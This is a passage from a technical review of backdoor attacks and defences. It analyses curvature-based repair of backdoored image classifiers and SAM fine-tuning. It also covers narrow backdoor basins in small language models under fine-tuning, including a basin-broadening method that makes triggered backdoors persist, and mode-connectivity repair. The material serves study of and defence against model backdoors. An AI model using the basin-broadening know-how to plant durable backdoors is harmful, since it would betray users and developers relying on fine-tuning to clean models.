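where J holds the first derivatives of the scores in the weights. When the classifier is almost certain of its answer, the first term is usually small whatever the label. The second term is small too if the label matches the answer. But suppose the classifier is almost certain that a triggered stop sign means "speed limit", and the label is "stop". Then p_k − y_k is close to 1 for "speed limit" and close to −1 for "stop", so the second derivatives of these scores enter at nearly full strength. The same weights can look flat when scored against the attacker's label and sharp when scored against the right one.

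A successful repair would then tend to lower the measured curvature automatically. Once the classifier confidently gives triggered images their correct labels, p_k − y_k shrinks, and the second term shrinks with it. The fall in curvature would be a result of the repair and could not explain it.

Two of the eight backdoors, CLB and SIG, are "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds triggers to training images without changing their labels, so the attacker's output is also the correct label for those images. The largest eigenvalues were still 717.6 for CLB and 514.1 for SIG. If the measured batches came unaltered from the training data, a conflict between the attacker's output and the correct label cannot explain these values.

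Neither description includes the curvature of the backdoor loss, so the results do not show whether these backdoors sit in narrow basins of that loss. Other work links such basins to fragile backdoors.

### The two-distribution account and its theorem

Karim and colleagues argue that training a backdoored model leads to a sharper minimum because the model must fit both clean and triggered images, which follow different rules. In the preprint, they add that a small trigger has to cause a large change in the prediction, and that adjusting the weights to achieve this makes the loss surface uneven.

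This argument goes from sensitivity to the input to sensitivity to the weights, but the two can differ. In a one-weight model with the score z = wx, the derivative of the score is w with respect to the input and x with respect to the weight. A large w therefore makes the score more sensitive to the input but no more sensitive to the weight.

In the 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues attribute the instability to the pairing of triggered images with wrong labels. Without the wrong labels, they argue, training would treat the trigger as a harmless variation and produce a robust clean model. The two clean-label backdoors in their own experiments are a counterexample. Both had an ASR of 100% before repair and eigenvalues in the same range as those of the attacks that change labels.

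The theorem concerns how fast the gradient can change. The gradient of a loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz if

‖∇ℓ(θ₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

for every pair of weight settings θ₁ and θ₂. The constant L is then an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian everywhere. Write L_c for the constant on clean samples and L_b for the constant on triggered samples with their right labels. The theorem states that L_b is a valid constant for the overall loss of the backdoored model, and that L_c < L_b. Karim and colleagues take this as support for their finding that backdoored models reach sharper minima.

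A higher limit on curvature does not imply higher curvature at the minimum. Suppose one loss has a curvature of 10 everywhere, and a second has a curvature of 1 within a distance of 5 from its minimum and 100 farther out. The second loss has the higher limit, but its minimum is ten times flatter.

The constants also describe the whole loss landscape rather than particular trained models. When the architecture and data are fixed, the loss is a single function of the weights, and the clean and backdoored classifiers are two points on the same landscape. The constants are therefore the same for both and cannot show that the loss is steeper around one than the other.

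The proof of L_c < L_b has another gap. Karim and colleagues start from the weights θ₁ of a trained backdoored model and suppose that a small change to θ₂ makes the model ignore the trigger. For a triggered image paired with its correct label, the gradient is large at θ₁, where the model misclassifies the image, and small at θ₂, where it classifies the image correctly. The gradient on clean images barely changes between θ₁ and θ₂. They infer that the constant must be larger for triggered samples than for clean ones.

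This assumes that a small change in the weights disables the backdoor, which is much of what the sharpness account is meant to explain. The inference fails even if we grant the assumption. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are 0.1 apart, and the gradient changes between them by 5 on triggered samples and by 1 on clean ones. Then L_b is at least 50 and L_c is at least 10, but L_c could still be 200, because the clean gradient may change faster between another pair of weight vectors. Karim and colleagues specify that they mean the smallest valid constants, but even these have to cover every pair.

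The stated constant for the overall loss is also loose. If a tenth of the samples carry the trigger, the average loss has a constant of at most 0.9L_c + 0.1L_b, which is less than L_b whenever L_c < L_b. Only the measurements, then, support the claim of sharper minima.

### Repair with Fisher information

Both of the group's repair methods use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions:

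F = average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

Here p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the label y of image x. Each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to one weight. A large entry on clean images means that ordinary predictions depend on that weight.

The preprint's method trains only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights, on clean images amounting to 1% of the training set. It uses natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix:

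θ_new = θ − α F⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

This lengthens steps along directions that barely affect the predictions and shortens them along sensitive ones. A penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean images close to their original values.

Karim and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), applied to different parts of the network. These are the results for the BadNets trigger. The eigenvalue covers the whole network in every row, even where only the last layer changed.

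| Part of the network trained | Largest eigenvalue | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 573.8 | 100% | 92.96% |
| Whole network, SGD | 4.42 | 4.87% | 85.92% |
| Convolutional layers only, SGD | 4.71 | 5.03% | 85.64% |
| Last layer only, SGD | 556.1 | 98.27% | 90.17% |
| Last layer only, natural gradient | 2.79 | 1.86% | 88.32% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removed most of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Fine-tuning only the last layer in the same way left the backdoor and the sharpness almost unchanged. Karim and colleagues attribute this failure to SGD getting stuck in bad local minima, which they expect when it trains a small network.

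That explanation does not fit a last layer trained on its own. With the earlier layers frozen, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so it has no separate bad minima. A likelier reason is slow progress, because the backdoored model already fits clean images well and its gradients are small. When Karim and colleagues extended SGD on the last layer from 100 passes through the data to 2,500, the ASR fell to 7% for Blend and 0.3% for SIG, but was still 82% for BadNets and 86% for Trojan. Natural gradient descent may succeed because it moves the weights much farther in directions where plain gradients are small.

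The 2024 method makes flatness an explicit goal. It minimises

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ_i F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

where L is the loss on clean images, θ̄ are the weights of the backdoored model, F̄_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix at those weights, and η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties. The last term protects clean accuracy. If two weights have importances of 4 and 0.01, moving the first by a given amount costs 400 times as much as moving the second.

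The middle term stands in for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which would take too long to compute at every step. Karim and colleagues justify it by stating that the largest eigenvalue is at most the trace of the Hessian, which is approximately the trace of F. The inequality holds if no eigenvalue is negative, but a neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and −3 give a trace of 2, which is less than the largest eigenvalue. A better explanation of the penalty is that Tr(F) is the average squared length of the gradient over single examples, so lowering it makes the prediction on each clean image less sensitive to the weights.

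On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the ASR of 14 backdoors by 95.9 points on average and clean accuracy by 2.3 points. On ImageNet, the average drops were 95.4 and 2.4 points. The hardest CIFAR-10 backdoor, built from combinations of ordinary image features, kept an ASR of 14.6%.

After repair, SIG had an attack success rate of about 1%, but only 55% of its triggered images received their true labels, compared with 87% for BadNets.

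The curvature figures for the repaired models should be treated with caution. For the four backdoors in the first table, the preprint's eigenvalues, traces and ASRs for natural gradient descent reappear in the 2024 paper as results of the new method, although the two methods train with different objectives. Some results for rival defences also reappear under other names. For the Blend trigger, an ASR of 2.13% with a clean accuracy of 88.93% is listed under adversarial weight masking in 2023 and under fine-tuning with SAM in 2024. Different methods are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the matching figures should count as one set of results. Small differences between defences in these papers are weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

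### Fine-tuning with SAM

In 2023 a separate group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues, developed a related defence by looking at individual neurons. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, they fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on clean images using a version of SAM that allows larger perturbations for larger weights. They tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, also with PreActResNet18, and gave the defender 5% of the training images.

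| CIFAR-10, average over ten backdoors | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% |

The results of plain fine-tuning varied widely around the average. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 1.7% for a BadNets trigger but left it at 94% for LF, whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAM lowered the average ASR from 89.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

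The two groups report very different results for plain fine-tuning. For the Blend trigger, Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and to 88.0% when the defender had 1% of the training images. Karim and colleagues report a fall from 100% to 4.8% with the same share of images. Both groups poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, used the same architecture, and fine-tuned for 100 passes with a learning rate of 0.01. Differences in the trigger or in the original training may explain the gap.

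To explain why SAM worked where plain fine-tuning failed, Zhu and colleagues compared how strongly each neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to clean and triggered versions of the same images. Neurons with a large difference are most closely tied to the backdoor. Across all ten backdoors, these neurons tended to have larger weight norms, a measure of the overall size of a neuron's weights. Plain fine-tuning barely changed the norms, while SAM reduced them, most of all in the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor.

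The size of the gradients accounts for the difference in movement. The clean gradient is small at the current weights, but SAM's second gradient, at the nearby point w + ε, is approximately

∇L(w + ε) ≈ ∇L(w) + Hε

Suppose the gradient along one weight is 0.001, the curvature is 100, and SAM moves 0.05 uphill before computing its second gradient. That second gradient is about 5, or 5,000 times the original. SAM therefore keeps moving the weights where plain training has almost stopped. Zhu and colleagues likewise observed much larger gradients under SAM, especially in the neurons tied to the backdoor.

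### Smoothing or movement of the weights

The approximation for SAM's gradient also shows why SAM's success does not settle whether flatness removes the backdoor. SAM moves the weights toward flatter minima, and the curvature along the way produces large weight changes. The backdoor could disappear because the final minimum is flat or because the weights moved far enough to break it. Zhu and colleagues favour an explanation based on weight changes, but their evidence is a correlation between norms and backdoor-related neurons. A direct test would shrink the norms of those neurons without SAM and measure the ASR.

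Some of the results from Karim and colleagues support movement as the explanation. When they removed the flatness penalty from their 2024 method, the average ASR over eight backdoors still fell from 99.7% to 4.6%, compared with 1.5% when the penalty was included, so about 97% of the reduction did not need it. Natural gradient descent on the last layer has no flatness penalty either, and plain fine-tuning of the whole network reached an eigenvalue of 4.42 although it does not optimise for flatness. In these cases the flat minimum may be a by-product of the training that removed the backdoor.

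In the preprint, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice between SGD and SAM. SAM left ASRs of 82% to 92% for six backdoors when applied to only the last layer, but lowered the BadNets ASR to 3.9% when applied to all layers, compared with 4.9% for SGD. Although SAM is designed to find flat minima, it did little when it could change only the last layer's 5,120 weights. Natural gradient descent removed most of the backdoor by changing those same weights.

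The flatness penalty lowered the remaining ASR, so smoothing may contribute to repair. But the penalty's gradient also moves the weights further, and the comparison did not control for that distance. A fairer test would fine-tune copies of one backdoored model until each had moved the same distance, with some ending in flatter regions than others. It would also have to account for the scale of the weights, which affects both the distance and the measured curvature.

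A backdoor can also coexist with a smoother loss. Karim and colleagues simulated an attacker who penalised sharpness while inserting the backdoor. The strongest penalty made the backdoor harder to insert, lowering the ASR before repair from 100% to 76%. But the backdoor survived repair slightly better, with an ASR of 7% afterwards, compared with 2% for the standard backdoor.

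## Narrow basins in backdoored language models

The curvature measurements on image classifiers did not cover the backdoor loss, so they can't show how far a model's weights can move before the trigger stops working. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this question for language models in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They argue that many backdoors disappear under ordinary SFT because conventional poisoning often leaves the model in a narrow, sharp basin of the backdoor loss, and even a modest parameter drift then moves it out.

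The experiments used three small models: Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The backdoors were inserted using Alpaca-52K, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with example answers. The triggers were the phrase "no cross, no crown", the word "DEPLOYMENT" and the phrase "Discussing Joe Biden". The attacker's target response was either an insult or a refusal. The later SFT data contained no triggers and trained the models to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or follow general instructions (GPTeacher-Instruct).

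### The probe

The probe starts from the backdoored weights, w_b, and moves them by controlled amounts along two orthogonal directions. If d₁ and d₂ are these directions, each of length 1, a point on the resulting map is

w(α, β) = w_b + α d₁ + β d₂

The backdoored model sits at α = 0, β = 0. Every other pair of values also gives a complete model, whose backdoor loss and ASR can be measured on triggered inputs. A grid with 21 values of α and 21 of β requires evaluating 441 models but no further training. The basin on this map is the region around the centre where the backdoor loss stays low and the ASR stays high.

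It is important to know which loss the map shows. Zhao and colleagues obtain a backdoored model by minimising what they call the backdoor objective on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. If a share π of the examples carries the trigger, the loss on the mixture is

L_mix = (1 − π) L_clean + π L_bd

With π = 0.1, a rise of 0.4 in this loss could mean that the backdoor loss has risen by 4 and the backdoor has failed, or that the clean loss has risen by 0.44 and the backdoor works as before. The ASR helps distinguish the two cases.

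A fall in ASR is still ambiguous, because a large enough displacement breaks any language model, and a model that produces nonsense no longer produces the attacker's sentence either. If the basin is narrow for the backdoor in particular, there would be a band of points where ASR has collapsed but clean accuracy has not. Ordinary SFT reaches such points, since the fine-tuned model performs its new task well but the trigger no longer works. Comparing ASR with clean accuracy at other points on the map would show how general the backdoor's fragility is.

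### Whether fine-tuning stays in the plotted plane

A model with 600 million weights can move in 600 million independent directions, and the map covers two of them. Zhao and colleagues introduce the map as a way to study the drift caused by SFT. That the two directions are orthogonal does not by itself connect them to fine-tuning, because almost any two directions drawn at random in such a space are nearly orthogonal. The connection depends on how much of the actual drift δ lies in the plane:

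share of the drift in the plane = ((δ·d₁)² + (δ·d₂)²) / ‖δ‖²

For two random directions and 600 million weights, this share averages 2 divided by 600 million. A drift of length 1 would then measure about 0.00006 on the map. The fine-tuned model would appear almost exactly at the centre of the basin, even if it had lost its backdoor. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) warns that loss plots in general have this problem, because random directions are very likely to be orthogonal to the path of training and so miss its most relevant features.

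An experiment in *GradVis* (2019) shows how much the choice of directions can change a plot of the loss landscape. It plots the same training run of a small image classifier along three pairs of directions. Along two random directions, the landscape looks noisy and fairly flat, and the training path barely leaves its starting point. Along the two directions in which the weights varied most during training, the path spirals into a minimum. The third plot uses the two sharpest directions, which are the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues.

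Principal component analysis of the saved checkpoints gives the directions of greatest variation. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) recommends plotting training paths along these directions, partly because the analysis shows how much of the movement each axis captures. However, *GradVis* points out that a random walk with a steady drift produces the same kind of path under this analysis. A smooth curve on such a plot is therefore weak evidence about the landscape.

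For a backdoor, one can also choose a plane that contains the fine-tuned model by pointing d₁ from the backdoored model toward it. Moving a distance ‖δ‖ along d₁ then ends exactly at the fine-tuned model, so the whole drift lies in the plane. A second SFT run on another task can supply d₂, after one subtracts the part that lies along d₁, and the plane then contains the backdoored model and both fine-tuned models. The checkpoints in between may still lie outside the plane, so one should compare each checkpoint's backdoor loss with the loss at the nearest point in the plane. If the checkpoint has a loss of 3 and the nearest point has a loss of 0.1, whatever weakened the backdoor at that stage lies outside the plane.

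What a narrow basin on the map would mean depends on the directions chosen, because the same minimum can be narrow along one axis and wide along another, as in the two-weight example. A narrow basin along the sharpest directions shows only that some drift could destroy the backdoor, while one along an actual SFT drift shows that that drift did destroy it. If the basin is narrow even along random directions, at lengths comparable to the SFT drift, the backdoor is fragile in general and the direction of fine-tuning hardly matters.

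Zhao and colleagues also claim that backdoor behaviour is typically concentrated in a low-dimensional, highly sensitive part of weight space. If that part had 1,000 of 600 million dimensions, a random displacement of length 10 would move the weights by only about 0.013 within it. The backdoor would then look robust on a plot of random directions, unless the plot extended very far. The claim is therefore easiest to reconcile with a visibly narrow basin if the plotted plane is aligned with the sensitive directions. SFT would also have to move the weights at least partly along those directions for the account to explain why the backdoor fades.

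### Whether leaving the basin explains the loss

Part of the explanation is true by definition, because a model with high backdoor loss after SFT has left the backdoor's basin. This would also be true if the basin were very wide and SFT had moved the parameters unusually far. A testable version of the claim is that the basin is narrow compared with the distance the parameters move during SFT, or that backdoors in narrower basins fade sooner under the same SFT.

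The abstract calls the basin narrow and the drift modest but gives no figure for either. Both descriptions depend on how one measures distance. If each of 600 million weights moves by 0.0001, the length of the drift is about 2.4. A drift of the same length confined to 100 weights would change each of them by about 0.24. Most people would call the first change tiny and the second large.

Scaling an actual drift δ avoids this difficulty. One can measure the ASR at weights w_b + tδ, where t = 0 is the backdoored model and t = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and find the value of t at which it collapses. A collapse at t = 0.1 means that SFT moved the model about ten times as far in that direction as was needed to disable the backdoor. A collapse at t = 0.9 means that the model has only just left the basin, and slightly shorter training might have left the backdoor in place. The drift leaves the basin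 in both cases, but the difference matters to a developer who hopes that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

A useful comparison is a random displacement of the same length ‖δ‖ as the SFT drift. If the ASR stays high after the random displacement but falls after the SFT drift, the basin is not narrow at that distance in most directions, and the question is why training on clean data moves the weights in a direction that lowers the ASR. Zhan and colleagues address this question with gradient compatibility, which, unlike a map of the backdoor loss, takes the clean data into account.

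The most demanding test would be to predict which backdoors survive fine-tuning. Researchers could insert many backdoors, measure the width of each basin along the drift from a trial SFT run, and then fine-tune on different data. If the widths predicted survival among models with similar drift, the geometry would provide information that the final ASR does not.

### Broadening the basin

Zhao and colleagues also inserted backdoors with a training method that broadens the basin, and these backdoors kept a high ASR across the models, attacks and SFT tasks they tested. This is stronger evidence than a map of the loss landscape, because a narrow basin and the later fading of a backdoor could both result from something else, such as the way the attacker trained the model. Here the researchers changed the supposed cause before SFT began, and the outcome changed in the direction they had predicted.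 They also compared the method with ordinary training and with SAM.

The intervention may have changed more than the width, however. The likeliest confounder is the strength of the backdoor, because a stronger backdoor has a wider basin even if nobody has smoothed anything. Consider a model that chooses between two outputs. Let the margin m be its score for the attacker's output minus its score for the alternative. The backdoor loss is then

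L_bd = log(1 + e^(−m))

and the attacker's output is the likelier one as long as m is positive. Suppose that two backdoors start with margins of 6 and 12, and that in both models each unit of drift lowers the margin by 2.

| | Weaker backdoor | Stronger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before SFT | 6 | 12 |
| Backdoor loss before SFT | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| Curvature of the backdoor loss along the drift | 0.0099 | 0.000025 |
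| Drift at which the attack stops working | 3 | 6 |

The weights affect the scores in the same way in both models, but the stronger backdoor tolerates twice the drift, and its loss starts out 400 times flatter. The loss is flatter because cross-entropy levels off as the model becomes certain. A researcher who measured only the loss could wrongly conclude that the stronger backdoor's scores are less sensitive to weight changes, when the difference is its larger margin.

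Strength also helped Zhan and colleagues' backdoors survive SFT, so a fair test of width would compare broadened and ordinary backdoors that have equal backdoor losses before SFT. Preferably their margins would be equal too, since losses this close to zero are hard to tell apart. If the broadened backdoors still survived SFT better, that would be better evidence that the shape of the basin helps them persist.

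The method could also have changed the drift itself. A model with different weights produces different gradients on the same clean data, so the broadened model may have moved less during SFT or in a different direction. Measuring ‖δ‖ for both models, and the ASR at equal distances from the starting weights, would show how much of the benefit came from tolerating drift and how much from avoiding it. Clean accuracy is less of a concern because Zhao and colleagues report that it stayed competitive.

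The success of broadening is compatible with the image-classifier results because Zhao and colleagues broadened a region where the attacker's output remains likely, while the image-classifier defenders smoothed the loss on clean images.

### Basins for ordinary abilities

Chen and colleagues, whose work on random and worst-case directions was described earlier, offer a broader theory of what fine-tuning preserves. They find that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights, but that the loss still rises sharply in the worst-case direction.

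In this account, the regions are nested. Pretraining creates a basic basin, where the model can understand language and hold a conversation. Later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding and safety. The model loses one of these abilities when its weights leave the corresponding basin, and loses all its abilities when they leave the basic basin. If so, benign fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside the corresponding basins, while adversarial fine-tuning quickly moves the weights out of them because it follows directions close to the worst case.

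The shape of these regions varies between studies. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that several popular open models keep their level of safety under random perturbations near the original weights, a pattern it calls a "safety basin". Their capabilities instead peak at the original weights and decline gradually as the perturbation grows. Chen and colleagues found plateaus for capabilities too. Model size may explain some of the difference. Scoring may also contribute, since Chen and colleagues found smoother landscapes with likelihood-based tests. The width of the basin for one behaviour does not reliably predict the width for another.

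The claim that staying inside a basin preserves an ability is partly circular, like the claim about leaving one. It becomes informative if a basin measured with random noise also limits the damage from training in an untested direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of the basin bounds the loss of performance under any fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the sharp worst-case direction, where a short step destroys the model's abilities no matter how wide the basin is when measured with random noise.

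A standard inequality for Gaussian noise shows how both can be true. Let A(w) be a score between 0 and 1, and let A_σ(w) be its average over many noisy copies of the model, each made by adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Then for any drift δ,

A_σ(w + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(A_σ(w)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the noisy copies score 0.95 on average. After a drift of length σ in any direction, the average is still at least 0.74. After a drift of 3σ, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.09.

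The noise is much longer than these drifts. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, its typical length is σ times the square root of 1.7 billion, or about 41,000σ. A model can thus tolerate random displacements 41,000σ long, while the inequality covers deliberate displacements of only one or two σ. The guaranteed distance grows with the basin, but the guarantee applies to the average score over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model without noise could score lower than that average.

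### From abilities to backdoors

The inequality also holds when the score A(w) measures something undesirable, such as the ASR. If a backdoor still worked on 95% of triggered inputs under noise of size σ, a drift of length σ would leave the noise-averaged ASR at 74% or more, regardless of the later training data. So basins can preserve backdoors too, but each backdoor needs its own measurement, because a model can stay inside its mathematics basin throughout SFT and still leave the backdoor's basin. Chen and colleagues measured only ordinary abilities and safety.

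The bound guarantees that a short drift does little harm in a wide basin. It gives no such guarantee for a narrow basin, but the drift may still follow a flat direction and leave the backdoor working. Zhao and colleagues need to show that a narrow basin leads to a lost backdoor, which no bound of this kind can establish. Their claim therefore depends on where SFT actually moves the weights.

Model size is another reason for caution in combining the two papers. Zhao and colleagues studied models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues find that larger models tolerate more random noise. If backdoor basins also grew with scale and drift stayed similar, larger models should keep their backdoors better. The bug-fixing agents of Zhan and colleagues show no steady trend with size, but their backdoors also differed in strength and gradient compatibility, so these results do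 not rule out an effect of size.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger basins would benefit developers because later training would do less damage to what a model has already learned. Larger basins could also protect a backdoor already in the model. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues report that fine-tuning on several tasks in succession unintentionally made backdoors more persistent, especially with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Such methods may shorten the drift or steer it away from directions that earlier behaviour depends on. Comparing the backdoor's ASR with and without these methods at equal drift lengths would help to separate the two effects.

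## Curved low-loss paths between two backdoored classifiers

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a barrier of high loss, but work from 2018 found that a simple curve can often join them so that every model along it has a low loss. Researchers call this mode connectivity, a mode being a low-loss solution that training has found. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used it to repair backdoored image classifiers in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. They joined two backdoored classifiers with a curve trained on a few clean images, and most of the models along the curve no longer responded to the trigger. (This is a different group from the one that studied narrow backdoor basins in language models.)

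### The curve and its training

The curve is a quadratic Bézier curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two given networks and t runs from 0 to 1. The middle point θ is a third full set of weights, and it is the only thing that training changes. The curve starts at w₁, bends toward θ, usually without reaching it, and ends at w₂.

Training minimises the average clean loss along the curve:

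L(θ) = average over t from 0 to 1 of L_clean(φ(t))

Each step draws a random t, builds the model φ(t), measures its loss on some clean images and adjusts θ. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is 2t(1 − t) ∇L_clean(φ(t)). The factor 2t(1 − t) is 0.5 at the middle of the curve, 0.18 at t = 0.1 and zero at the ends. The middle of the curve therefore has the most influence on θ, and the models near the ends are partly determined by a θ fitted mainly to the middle.

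If θ is the average of w₁ and w₂, the curve is a straight line. Let s be the distance and direction by which θ departs from that average. Then

φ(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂ + 2t(1 − t) s

so s measures the bend. When the straight line already has a low clean loss, training has little reason to bend it.

A small clean dataset is enough to find a usable curve. Zhao and colleagues connected two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with a curve trained on 2,500 images, and accuracy dropped by at most 5 points along it. With 1,000 images, the drop was at most 10 points. Accuracy was usually lowest near the middle of the curve.

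### Repairing two classifiers with the same backdoor

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a white block to the bottom right corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the attacker's label. They trained two classifiers on this data, both using VGG, a 16-layer convolutional network. The attack success rates were 99.9% and 98%, and the accuracies on clean images were 85% and 87%. They took the clean images for the curve from the test set and used a separate 5,000 test images for evaluation.

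Most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger. With 50 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had an ASR of 2.5% and a clean accuracy of 63%. Clean accuracy rose to 77% with 250 images, 80% with 500, 83% with 1,000 and 88% with 2,500, while the ASR stayed between 0.8% and 3.3%. Away from the ends of the curve, the error on triggered images, scored against their true labels, followed a similar course to the ordinary test error. The models had therefore gone back to predicting the true labels of triggered images.

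The next table compares the curve with other repairs. It includes results for a ResNet on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. The researchers added the random noise to the weights of the first endpoint.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images | CIFAR-10, 50 | SVHN, 2,500 | SVHN, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 88%, 1.1% | 63%, 2.5% | 96%, 2.5% | 89%, 4.3% |
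| Fine-tuning | 84%, 1.5% | 46%, 2.8% | 96%, 14% | 89%, 63% |
| Retraining from scratch | 50%, 0.4% | 20%, 2.1% | 87%, 3% | 34%, 2.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88%, 43% | 81%, 82% | 96%, 80% | 91%, 92% |
| Random noise | 21%, 97% | 21%, 97% | 13%, 51% | 13%, 51% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, but the curve gave higher clean accuracy. On SVHN with 250 images, the two methods had equal clean accuracy, but the curve removed the backdoor better, while fine-tuning left an ASR of 63%. The curve was less reliable with 50 SVHN images, where its ASR was 16%.

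Some of the difference depends on settings. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000 images at a low learning rate, it kept more clean accuracy than the curve but also an ASR of about 40%. The curve's own setting is t, which is 0.1 in the reported models for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for ResNet on both datasets and 0.7 for VGG on SVHN. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR to find the best t. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing a model whose clean accuracy is about 6 points below that of the endpoint, but they derived this rule from the same experiments. The ASR varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, using different starting points and learning rates.

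### How close t = 0.1 is to the backdoored model

At t = 0.1, the three coefficients of the curve are 0.9² = 0.81, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.1² = 0.01. The repaired model is thus a mixture of 81% of the first backdoored classifier, 18% of the trained middle point and 1% of the second backdoored classifier. Its displacement from the first classifier is

φ(0.1) − w₁ = 0.18 (θ − w₁) + 0.01 (w₂ − w₁)

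Nearly all of this movement is toward θ. The 81% is a share of a mixture and doesn't measure how far the point has moved. If θ is far away, moving 18% of the way there can still cover a large distance.

Along this curve, the region where the backdoor works ends before t = 0.1, while the clean basin continues. With 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy at t = 0.1 was 3 points higher than at the endpoint, so general damage to the model cannot explain the fall in attack success rate. The backdoor region could still be wide in other directions, because training on clean images determined the direction of this curve.

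The noise test looks like evidence that the backdoor survives across a wide region of weight space. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints at that weight, so the noise vector is about as long as the distance from w₁ to w₂. If θ is also about that far from w₁, the noise moved the model at least five times as far as the curve does by t = 0.1, and the ASR was still 97%.

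But clean accuracy had fallen to 21%. A ten-class model that gives the attacker's label to every image has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, so a noisy model could have an ASR of 97% because it gives that label to most images, with or without the trigger. Counting how often the noisy models gave the attacker's label to clean images would show whether this happened. Zhao and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored model and found low clean accuracy and high ASR among them. They conclude that chance is unlikely to produce a good repaired model, and the data support this. Comparing the width of the backdoor region in different directions would require noise as short as the curve's displacement.

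### Finding clean models or making them

The experiment has two possible interpretations. Models without the backdoor may already lie between any two backdoored classifiers, so that the curve passes through them. Or training θ on clean images may remove the backdoor, much as fine-tuning does, and the two endpoints may matter little. Every setting of the weights already exists in one sense, so the useful question is whether the endpoints or the clean data determine the result.

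Zhao and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it but could not touch the defender's clean images. The attacker released two classifiers already joined by a curve of backdoored models, and the attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images everywhere on that curve. The defender then trained a new curve between the same two classifiers on clean images, and most models on it between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 were repaired. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 clean images, the attack succeeded on 3.8% of triggered images and clean accuracy was 90%.

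Both curves have the same endpoints and formula and differ only in θ. So the region between two backdoored classifiers contains both backdoored and repaired models, and the data used to train θ determine which ones the curve passes through. This favours repair by training. Fine-tuning did nearly as well against this attacker, with an ASR of 4.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%. However, the attack shrank the repaired part of the curve, and Zhao and colleagues tested only this strategy, on one dataset and architecture.

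Clean training alone is not enough to remove a backdoor, however. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two curves from one CIFAR-10 classifier backdoored with an invisible trigger. The first curve ended at a slightly fine-tuned copy of the classifier. Clean loss and backdoor loss were both low along this whole curve, so the backdoor survived.

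The second curve connected the original network to a rearranged copy of itself. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's connections to match, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. Peng and colleagues chose the order that made the copy's neurons match the original's as badly as possible. The backdoor loss rose sharply along the curve to this copy, although both ends contained the same working backdoor. The copy added no information about the task or the trigger, so its position in weight space must have caused the rise.

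The training objective suggests why. A straight line to a slightly fine-tuned copy already has a low clean loss, so θ can stay near the midpoint and the curve stays in the backdoored region. If the copy is distant, the straight line crosses a barrier, and training has to move θ a long way to restore performance on the clean task. Because the training data is clean, this move need not restore the backdoor.

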